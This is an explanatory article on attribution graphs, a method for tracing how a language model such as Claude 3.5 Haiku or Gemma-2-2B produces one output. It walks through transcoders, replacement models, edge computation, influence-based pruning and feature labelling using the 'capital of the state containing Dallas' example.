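# Attribution graphs: explaining a single output of a language model, and what makes such an explanation satisfactory

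## What happens in one forward pass, and what there is to explain

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model took to turn one prompt into one output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the method in March 2025. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

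A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. The model may have gone through similar steps, or it may have taken a shortcut, such as recalling the ending of a very similar sentence from its training text. Both routes lead to "Austin", so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both routes at once. Explaining this output would require determining which route the computation took, and to do that we need to know what the computation consists of.

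### From tokens to scores

Claude, like most current language models, is a transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and produces one new token at a time. Each new token takes one run of the computation, called a forward pass. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, splits the Dallas prompt into eleven tokens: a marker for the start of the text, "Fact", the colon, and the eight remaining words. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a public web tool for drawing attribution graphs, displays this split.

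The model first looks up each of the eleven tokens in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary. It copies out these vectors, which are called embeddings. From then on, there is one running vector at each position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the source of much of this terminology, gives the vector's length as perhaps hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

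Attention layers then alternate with MLP layers (short for "multi-layer perceptron"). Each of them takes the running vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. With x for the vector, one round looks like this:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 such rounds. Since the layers only add, whatever an early layer contributed stays in the vector unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. The model also rescales the vector before each step, but most accounts leave this out of the equations.

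An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵤ nᵤ wᵤ, where nᵤ = g(x · kᵤ)

Each neuron u has an input pattern kᵤ and an output vector wᵤ. The product x · kᵤ measures how well the current vector x matches the pattern. Applying a function g to this product gives the neuron's activation nᵤ. In the simplest case, g turns negative values into zero. The layer scales each neuron's output vector by its activation and adds up the results. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers.

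An MLP layer at the position of "Dallas" could add information related to Texas this way. But the model has to produce its answer at the position of "is", where the vector initially encodes little more than that word. A transformer with no layers would have only that word to go by. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best it could do is reproduce how often one token follows another, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". Information about Dallas, states or capitals has to reach the last position through attention layers, which move it from earlier positions to later ones.

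After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix. This yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, the logit. A function with the name softmax converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p("Austin") = exp(logit of "Austin") / Σ exp(logit of each token)

For the Dallas prompt, we need to explain how far the logit of "Austin" at the eleventh position exceeds the other logits, since raising all of them by the same amount would leave the output probabilities unchanged.

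Because every layer adds to the same vector, that logit is a sum. Ferrando and colleagues show that it can be split into one term for each part of each attention layer, one for each MLP layer and one for the embedding of the final token. Each term is the amount by which that component directly raised or lowered the logit. This explains only the last step of the computation, because the amount a late MLP layer contributes depends nonlinearly on everything that earlier layers added to its input. To learn why that layer raised the logit for "Austin", one has to go back a step and ask which components produced its input.

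### Where a head takes information from, and what it copies

An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own weights, which run side by side. Elhage and colleagues observed that the work of a head falls into two halves that one can study separately. The query-key half determines where the head takes information from. At position i it computes a score for each position j up to and including i, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

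score(i, j) = xᵢ · QK · xⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

QK is a matrix of learned weights, and d is the internal dimension of the head, often 64 or 128. The weights aᵢⱼ together form the attention pattern. What the head copies from those positions depends on the output-value half, a different learned matrix OV:

output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ · OV)

Suppose a head at "is" puts nearly all its weight on "Dallas". The query-key half explains that choice of position. The output-value (OV) half, together with what earlier layers have added at "Dallas", determines whether the head moves the city's name to "is", the fact that the city is in Texas, or only the fact that the word is a proper noun.

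Researchers have found it harder to interpret what an attention head copies than where it copies from. A plot of the attention pattern shows which positions the head connects. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the vector copied between them as dense and unconstrained, with no reason for any one of its numbers to match something a person could name. The plot also doesn't show why the head took information from those positions, because the attention scores come from matching two vectors that are just as dense.

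The split produces observable errors. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raised the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The query-key half of such a head links "keep" with "in" and "at", and the output-value half links "keep" with "mind" and "bay", but neither half has access to all three words of a phrase. The head therefore also raises the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". These errors are baffling if one sees only the model's outputs, but they are expected given the two matrices.

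Attribution graphs use an earlier technique of running the model once, recording the attention patterns, and then treating them as constants. In a model made only of attention layers, this makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, so it is easy to calculate how much each token contributed. Because attribution graphs fix the attention patterns, they don't explain why each head attended where it did.

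### Full access without understanding

All of this is arithmetic, so anyone who has the weights can run the same prompt and get the same logits. "Austin" would follow from a printout of every embedding, score, activation and sum in the Dallas run, but someone reading the printout would not know whether the model had used Texas as an intermediate step.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) described this problem for networks that recognise images or play Go. Researchers have all the weights and elementary operations and can inspect any activation, yet Lillicrap and Kording wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how the processing works.

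A language model can be hard to understand even when it is small and its workings are known. Elhage and colleagues studied one-layer models with no MLP layers. One can multiply out the matrices of such a model until every entry gives how strongly one token directs attention to another or raises the score of a third. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single one of these matrices has about 2.5 billion entries. The researchers concluded that they understood such a model in the way one understands a large database and what it means to query it, but that it still contained far too much for a person to hold in mind.

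An explanation therefore needs some form of compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but Lillicrap and Kording note that three rules are enough never to lose one. Nobody has found such a short list for Go. They suspected that networks with broad abilities would resemble Go, because most of what such a network has learned is particular and does not follow from anything else. They give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children and clowns. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) offers a more optimistic view. It says that a satisfying description may not exist for every trained network, but that it is reasonable to expect at least a description shorter than a list of all weights and activity values.

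The pessimistic argument applies to a whole network and everything it has learned. It is weaker against explaining a single output, because an explanation of "Austin" can presumably leave out what the model learned about balloons. We have to try this to find out how much remains after all such omissions and whether a person can understand it.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Describing the printout in larger units would shorten it, and the neuron is the obvious unit. Some neurons respond to one kind of thing. If they all did, with one for Texas and another for capital cities, a list of the active ones might come close to an explanation. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars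 and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations.

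The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of several neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some concepts' directions must overlap, and reading off one concept then picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference. It does limited damage as long as few concepts are present at once. Two concepts can even share a single dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative. If both are rare enough, a simple nonlinear readout recovers each almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

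*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, as a small counterexample from Bricken and colleagues shows. Their model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and receives four equally common kinds of input, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one kind, the model's average cross-entropy loss is about 0.8 nats. If it responds to two kinds, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no superposition.

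Whatever the cause, many researchers stopped looking for meaning in single neurons and turned to features. Olah and colleagues used the word for directions in activation space, which they took to be the fundamental units of neural networks. Bricken and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure that approximates a layer's activations as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature and fᵢ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given input. From a layer of 512 neurons they extracted sets of between 512 and 131,072 features. They left open whether a network is in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. In work on attribution graphs, a feature is a learned unit of this sort, active on few inputs and often matching a concept that a person can name; it belongs to a transcoder, a sparse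 substitute for an MLP layer. The turn away from neurons is itself in dispute, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons do about as well when one measures them in the right place.

A circuit is a set of these units and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. For the two-step route to "Austin", we would hope to find features for Dallas that activate features for Texas, which then combine with features for "capital" to raise the logit for "Austin".

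### One output, or something more general

People who ask how a model answers the Dallas prompt may mean different things. They may be asking about its behaviour over many prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) studied 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. An automatic procedure found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of the graphs. People checked the other three and found such features in two. This is good evidence that the model usually represents the intermediate place, but it doesn't show what happened in the one remaining case, where the model may have reached its answer another way or the graph may have missed the step.

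They may instead want to know what a particular feature does. This requires examining which inputs activate it and what it changes later in the network, over as wide a range of text as possible. In the image network, Olah and colleagues rotated pictures of curves and saw one curve detector stop responding as the detector for the next orientation became active. Similar work could show that a feature represents Texas wherever it occurs. It would not show whether that feature had any effect on "Austin", because a feature can be active in a run without contributing to the output.

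How training produced the behaviour is another question, with its own methods, such as tracing an output to the training documents that influenced it. Lillicrap and Kording thought this question more promising, because the code that defines a network able to learn to recognise objects fits in under 100 lines and researchers understand it. An answer might identify the texts from which the model learned that Austin is the capital of Texas, but it would not explain how the model used that knowledge when it reached the eleventh token of the prompt.

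An attribution graph is meant to explain one output for one prompt. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) write in *circuit-tracer* that such a circuit should show which features caused the output and what caused each of those features to activate. For the output "Austin", this means tracing the causes back from the logit, feature by feature, to the tokens of the prompt.

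## How an attribution graph is computed

Tracing the causes of "Austin" back from its logit becomes difficult at the first MLP layer along the way, because thousands of nonlinear neurons connect that layer's input to its output.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) described the difficulty for two features on either side of such a layer, with activations z and z′. We can calculate the derivative of z′ with respect to z, the rate at which the later activation changes with the earlier one. But this derivative depends on the state of every neuron in between, so it changes from input to input. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt. We wouldn't know from this whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether on other prompts the Polish feature is active and the later one isn't.

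One approach replaces the MLP layer with a substitute that is easier to trace through. Anthropic's March 2025 method builds on this idea.

### A sparse substitute for an MLP layer

The substitute is a transcoder. It takes the MLP layer's input x and predicts the layer's output in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each feature. The product of this row with x, plus a constant from b_enc, is the feature's input. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves the others unchanged, which gives the feature's activation. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column for each feature. The transcoder multiplies each column by its feature's activation, then adds up the results and the constant b_dec.

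So far this is the same calculation as in the MLP layer itself, with features in place of neurons. The differences are in width and training. A transcoder usually has far more features than the residual stream has numbers. The ones that Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used for the Qwen-3 family of open models have 163,840 per layer. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the transcoder, so as to minimise

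‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the true output and the prediction. The second is the sum of all activations, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

With the neurons out of the way, the route from one feature to another is short. The earlier feature adds its decoder vector d to the residual stream, scaled by its activation z. The later feature multiplies the stream by its encoder vector e′. At a single token position, the earlier feature therefore contributes

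z × (d · e′)

to the later feature's input. Only z depends on the prompt. The product d · e′ is a virtual weight, which stays the same on every prompt and so bears on general claims about the model.

Dunefsky and colleagues also calculated what a feature receives through an attention head. They applied the calculation repeatedly to find the features that contributed most to a given feature, then the ones that contributed most to each of those, and so on back to the tokens. To check whether the transcoder's features were harder to interpret than those of a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces its input instead of predicting a layer's output, they examined 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's.

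### Features that write to many layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, changed where the features write. This is the methods paper that accompanied the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its cross-layer transcoder has a set of features for each layer, and a feature that reads at layer 3 helps to predict the MLP outputs of layer 3 and of every later layer. With the layer in brackets, the encoder and decoder are

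a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the prediction for the true MLP output y(ℓ). JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that gives zero for any input below a learned threshold. The matrix W_dec(2→5) contains what the features of layer 2 add to the output of layer 5. A feature therefore has only one activation but can have different effects at different layers.

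All layers train together, on the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖ · aᵢ(ℓ))

In the sparsity loss, dᵢ(ℓ) stands for all the decoder vectors of feature i joined end to end, and c is a constant that the researchers choose. Because tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off at one, strengthening an already strongly active feature adds little to the loss, and the total is close to a count of the active features. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vectors prevents a feature from lowering its loss by using a tiny activation and making up for it with enormous decoder vectors.

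Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on average, and an error of 21.7%. The graph has to account for this error.

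### The replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the cross-layer transcoder's prediction. The attention layers run as usual. During training, the transcoder's inputs always came from the original model. In the replacement model, the inputs to the features at layer 10, for example, depend on the outputs of the features at layers 1 to 9, so small early errors can grow into large ones.

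Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model by comparing its most likely next token with the original model's on varied passages of text. To leave out trivial cases, they kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on about 50% of these tokens. Replacements built from smaller transcoders, or from transcoders that write only to their own layer, agreed less often.

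This test is demanding because a mistake anywhere in the network can change the top token, and including the easy tokens would presumably have raised the figure. Such frequent agreement is impressive for a model with no MLP neurons. But for the other half of the prompts, the replacement model is no use as it stands. If it completes the Dallas prompt with "Houston", tracing its steps would explain an output that the original model never gave.

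### Making it exact on one prompt

We can get around this if we only want to explain one prompt. We first run the original model on the prompt and record what happens inside it. We then build a local replacement model that uses these records in several places.

It takes over the recorded attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, which are the numbers by which the model divides the residual vector to rescale it. At every layer and every token position, it also adds an error term to the transcoder's prediction:

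ε = y − ŷ

This is the difference between the MLP output in the original run and what the transcoder predicted for it.

The local replacement model therefore gives the same logits as the original. Up to the first MLP layer, both do the same calculations on the same embeddings. At that layer the features predict ŷ, and adding ε gives y, the original MLP's output. The next attention layer then gets the same input as in the original run and uses the same attention pattern, so its output is the same. The same argument applies to every later layer.

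This exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. The outputs would match even if none of its features were active, because the error terms would then make up the entire output of every MLP layer. The match also holds only for this prompt. If we replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland", we would be using error terms and attention patterns recorded on a different sentence. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. The match also doesn't show that the local replacement model reaches its output by the same steps as the original model. They call this property mechanistic faithfulness and have to test it by experiment.

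The construction removes nearly all nonlinear steps. Attention and normalization are linear once the attention patterns and normalization denominators are fixed. Features replace the MLP neurons, and the error terms are constants. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation function. The result is a very large but ordinary neural network whose neurons are the features at each token position.

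### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a diagram of this network on the prompt. It has four types of nodes:

- An embedding node stands for one token of the prompt.
- A feature node stands for one active feature at one token position. A feature that is active at both "Dallas" and "is" has two nodes.
- An error node stands for the error term at one layer and position. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where it came from.
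- An output node stands for the logit of one candidate next token. The open-source library of Hanna and colleagues includes the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, with a maximum of ten.

An edge from a source s to a target t gives the direct effect of s on t:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The activation a(s) measures how strongly the source feature was active, and the weight w(s→t) is the amount each unit of this activation adds to the target's input. Embedding and error nodes have no activation, so their weights are computed from their whole vectors.

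"Direct" here means without passing through another feature. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the name of a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". Features for the word "Digital" have an edge to the logit of "DAG" because attention heads carry some of these features' output straight to the last position. The "Digital" features also activate features that promote a "D" at that position, and those features raise the logit too. The graph shows this second route as a chain of separate edges.

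For two features, the weight is

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d(s, ℓ) · J(ℓ) · e(t)

The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. Here d(s, ℓ) is the decoder vector that the source adds at layer ℓ, and e(t) is the target's encoder vector. If the target is a logit, the vector that the model uses to score the logit's token replaces e(t).

The Jacobian J(ℓ) in between is a matrix of derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the residual stream at the target's position and layer changes with one number in the residual stream at the source's. In the original model, these rates would depend on every nonlinear step along the way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate them with stop-gradients, which are instructions to the software to treat a quantity as a constant when it takes derivatives. They put stop-gradients on the attention patterns, the normalisation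 denominators and the MLP outputs. The stop-gradients on the MLP outputs also exclude paths through other features from the edge, so that the graph doesn't count them twice.

Now information can get from one layer to the next in only two ways. It can stay where it is in the residual stream, or it can go through an attention head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and by the head's OV matrix. The Jacobian is the sum over all routes made of such steps. Suppose that the source is at "Dallas", the target is at the next token, "is", and there are two attention layers between them with one head each. Leaving aside the rescaling, this gives

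J = α₁ OV₁ + α₂ OV₂ + α₁β₂ OV₁OV₂ + β₁α₂ OV₁OV₂

where α₁ and α₂ are the weights that the two heads at "is" put on "Dallas". In the first term, the first head moves the information to "is" and it stays there. In the second, it stays at "Dallas" until the second head moves it. The other two terms cover the routes through both heads. A head can also copy from its own position, so β₂ is the weight that the second head at "is" puts on "is", and β₁ is the weight that the first head at "Dallas" puts on "Dallas". A real model has an enormous number of such routes, but the software never has to list them.

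### Why the edges add up

The edges into a feature sum exactly to its input:

input of t = Σ_s A(s→t)

This is because the residual stream is a sum. Everything in it at the target's position came from an embedding, a feature or an error term, either at that position or through the fixed attention heads. Multiplying the sum by the encoder vector gives the same result as multiplying each vector in it separately and adding the results. This is exact once we have fixed the attention patterns and denominators. If the transcoder has constants such as b_enc and b_dec, they add one more number to the sum that doesn't belong to any node.

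The edges explain the feature's input rather than its activation, though the two are equal when the feature is active. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to diffusion models that generate images, gives two reasons for this choice. The input is a sum of contributions from its sources, whereas the activation isn't, and the input is informative even when the feature is inactive. If some sources add 2 to a feature's input and others subtract 3, its activation is zero, but the decomposition still shows what kept it inactive. Standard attribution graphs leave out inactive features.

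### A toy example

Here is a complete graph with invented numbers. Suppose the Dallas prompt activates only two features, one for Texas at the position of "Dallas" and one for capitals at the position of "capital". We want to explain the logit of "Austin", which is 2.0 at the position of "is".

| Target | Source | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Austin" logit | Texas feature | 3.0 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
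| "Austin" logit | capital feature | 2.0 × 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Austin" logit | error node | | 0.4 |
| "Austin" logit | token "state" | | −0.2 |
| Texas feature | token "Dallas" | | 2.4 |
| Texas feature | error node | | 0.6 |
| capital feature | token "capital" | | 2.0 |

The four edges into the logit add up to 2.0. The two edges into the Texas feature add up to 3.0, which is its activation, and the capital feature's activation of 2.0 comes entirely from its own token. The edges show that the Texas feature was the largest direct influence on "Austin" and was active mostly because of the word "Dallas".

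We can also divide the logit among the nodes that have no incoming edges by multiplying the edge weights along each path. "Dallas" contributes 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96 and "capital" contributes 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6, while "state" subtracts 0.2. The error nodes contribute 0.4 directly and another 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 through the Texas feature, for a total of 0.64. Almost a third of the logit therefore comes from error nodes, which the graph can't explain, although their direct contribution is only a fifth of the logit.

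The weight of 0.4 between Texas and "Austin" is specific to this prompt. The Texas feature is at the token "Dallas" and the logit is at "is", so only attention heads can connect them. If a single head makes the connection, halving its attention to "Dallas" would reduce the weight to 0.2, and the Texas feature would contribute only 0.6 at the same activation.

The edges linearly divide up the values that occurred in this run, so they can mispredict a changed run, where features may switch on or off. Suppose we remove the contribution of "Dallas" to the Texas feature, which leaves an input of 0.6. Based on the edges, we would expect the logit to fall by 0.96. But if the feature's JumpReLU threshold is 1.0, its activation drops to zero and the logit falls by 1.2.

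### From one edge to millions

Real graphs are far bigger than this. Hanna and colleagues computed one for the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, and their annotated version has six Texas features at the position of "Dallas", in layers 4 to 20, rather than one. Ameisen and colleagues report that around a hundred features are active at each token position, and that even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Researchers therefore prune the graph before they try to read it.

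A single backward pass gives every edge into one target, so the edges don't have to be calculated one at a time. A backward pass, which is also used to train neural networks, starts from one quantity and works back through the layers to find how sensitive that quantity is to everything before it. Here the software starts with the target's encoder vector at the place where the target reads its input. With the stop-gradients in place, the pass produces a vector of sensitivities at each earlier position and layer. The edge from a source is the dot product of this vector with what the source added there. Running one such pass for each feature and logit completes the graph.

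For a logit, Hanna and Ameisen start from the token's scoring vector minus the average scoring vector over the vocabulary. This correctly gives an edge of zero to a source that raises all logits equally.

The number of passes grows with the number of active features, and hence with the length of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen limited the number of passes by tracing back from only the 7,500 most influential features. A graph then took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion. Earlier researchers found circuits by switching off one feature at a time and rerunning the model, which takes a forward pass per feature. Others used gradients through the nonlinear steps, but Hanna and colleagues note that these gave only rough estimates.

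### Transcoders that write to one layer

The method also works with per-layer transcoders, like those of Dunefsky and colleagues, instead of cross-layer ones. Each feature then predicts only its own layer's output. Nodes, error terms and fixed attention patterns work as before, but the weight of an edge is the product of one decoder vector, the Jacobian and one encoder vector, with no sum over layers. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this formula for Gemma-3-4B, which takes both images and text.

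However, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders produce different graphs. In many models the residual stream grows in size from layer to layer, so information from an early layer fades in comparison unless later layers keep strengthening it. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for this at every layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues show a per-layer graph with a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer graph, the only Copenhagen features are in layer 1, and they write directly to all the later layers. On average, a path from a token to a logit had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

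Shorter paths are easier to read and less fragile, because a chain of seven features breaks if the transcoder has failed to learn any one of them. But the original model may work through those steps one after another. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and then features for the city and the country reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this, so it misdescribes the original model if that model takes the same steps.

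### What it costs

Training the transcoders takes almost all of the computing time, but researchers do it only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, they estimate about 3,844 hours, assuming 5 million features and three times as much text.

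The memory and computing power that a cross-layer transcoder needs rise steeply with the model's depth, because every feature has a decoder vector for its own layer and for each later one. A model with 16 layers requires 136 decoder matrices, compared with 16 for per-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features per layer and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Its 136 decoder matrices hold about 18 billion numbers, while the model itself has around one billion parameters. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the recorded activations for 300 million tokens of text from roughly 20 terabytes to about 4.

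It isn't clear that cross-layer transcoders are worth using instead of per-layer ones. In tests reported in an August 2025 review of the field by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, cross-layer transcoders generally did better, even with the same number of parameters, but per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. It is also possible to avoid training transcoders altogether. Arora and colleagues trace circuits through the model's own MLP neurons, and on a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

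### Tools that anyone can use

Most people don't need to train transcoders, because they can download ones that others have trained. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the main software for computing attribution graphs, Hanna and colleagues' library circuit-tracer, in May 2025, two months after the original papers. The library computes and displays graphs and lets users change the activations of features to see what happens, but it doesn't train transcoders. At first it worked with two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Its package page now also lists per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion, and a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Gemma-2-2B needs a graphics card with about 15 gigabytes of memory, which Google's Colab offers for free.

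Neuronpedia's web tool runs the same library, and users had made more than 7,000 graphs with it by August 2025. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced a new kind of graph for Qwen3-1.7B. It uses work by the research group OpenMOSS that also replaces the attention layers with sparse features. The new graph shows which pairs of features led an attention head to attend to a position.

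If a model has no transcoders yet, researchers can train them with CLT-Forge, a library by Draye and colleagues, which then passes them to circuit-tracer to compute the graphs. EleutherAI has released another library, Attribute, that also computes graphs from cross-layer transcoders. All of these tools need access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can't use them on Claude.

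## From the raw graph to an account a person can read

The diagram that Anthropic published for the Dallas prompt has a few labelled boxes with arrows between them. The features in the raw graph have index numbers instead of names, and there are far too many edges to read. An algorithm does part of the reduction, and people do the rest by deciding what the remaining features mean, which belong together and which to show.

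### Ranking nodes by influence

The algorithm has to identify which nodes matter for the output. Looking only at edges into the logit would miss nodes that affect it through other nodes, as the token "Dallas" does in the toy graph above.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate an influence score that takes every path into account. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight and divide it by the total for all edges entering the same node, so that each node's inputs sum to one. In the toy graph, the edges entering the logit have weights of 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, and their absolute values add up to 2.4. The Texas feature therefore has a share of 0.5, the capital feature 0.25, the error node 1/6 and the token "state" 1/12. One level down, the token "Dallas" has a share of 0.8 in the Texas feature and an error node has the other 0.2, while the token "capital" has a share of 1 in the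 capital feature.

These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A² therefore contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because edges only run forward through the model. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels everything except I, which is why the inverse gives the sum. The logit's row of B contains the influence of every node. If the graph has several logits, the algorithm averages their rows, weighted by the probabilities of the tokens.

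The toy graph has no paths longer than two steps. The Texas feature has an influence of 0.5, and "Dallas" has 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The capital feature and its token have 0.25 each. The error node that feeds the logit has 1/6, the one that feeds the Texas feature has 0.1, and "state" has 1/12. These influences add up to 1.75. The algorithm keeps nodes in order of influence, starting with the highest, until they make up a set fraction of the total, 80% by default. Here the first four nodes make up exactly 80%, so it keeps them and drops "state" and both error nodes.

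A second step prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. It scores each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it leads to, then keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up about 98% of the total score.

Taking absolute values discards the sign of an effect. The token "state" lowered the logit of "Austin", but its influence score would be the same if it had raised the logit by the same amount. Two sources that contribute +5 and −5 to a feature cancel out, yet both get a high score. Keeping both can be justified, since the feature would change if either were absent, but the score doesn't measure how much a node contributed to the output. Ameisen and colleagues mention the option of setting negative edges to zero instead, which would hide anything that suppressed the output.

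Pruning can also make a graph look better than it is. In the pruned toy graph, the two remaining edges into the logit add up to 1.8 out of 2.0, although error nodes had accounted for 0.64. The completeness score, which measures how much of the nodes' input comes from features and tokens rather than errors, therefore counts everything that pruning removed as an error. Ameisen and colleagues give the following figures for one prompt, an acronym like the "DAG" example:

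| Fraction of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

There is no obvious place to stop pruning the graph. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, and going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. They do have some evidence for ranking nodes by influence. When they ablated every feature on 20 prompts, influence predicted the effect on the output better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the logit did.

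With the default settings, pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. For the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues tagged nodes that interested them, then ran an additional round of pruning that kept the tagged nodes. Even the interactive graphs that accompany the paper therefore reflect some human selection.

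### Labels

Someone then has to work out what the remaining features represent. Anthropic's interface for this shows passages in which a feature was active, from strongly to barely, and the output tokens it directly promotes or suppresses. Features in early layers are usually easy to label because they respond to one word or a few related ones. Late-layer features that promote particular tokens are usually easy too, and get labels like "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and researchers may also have to look at what they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable.

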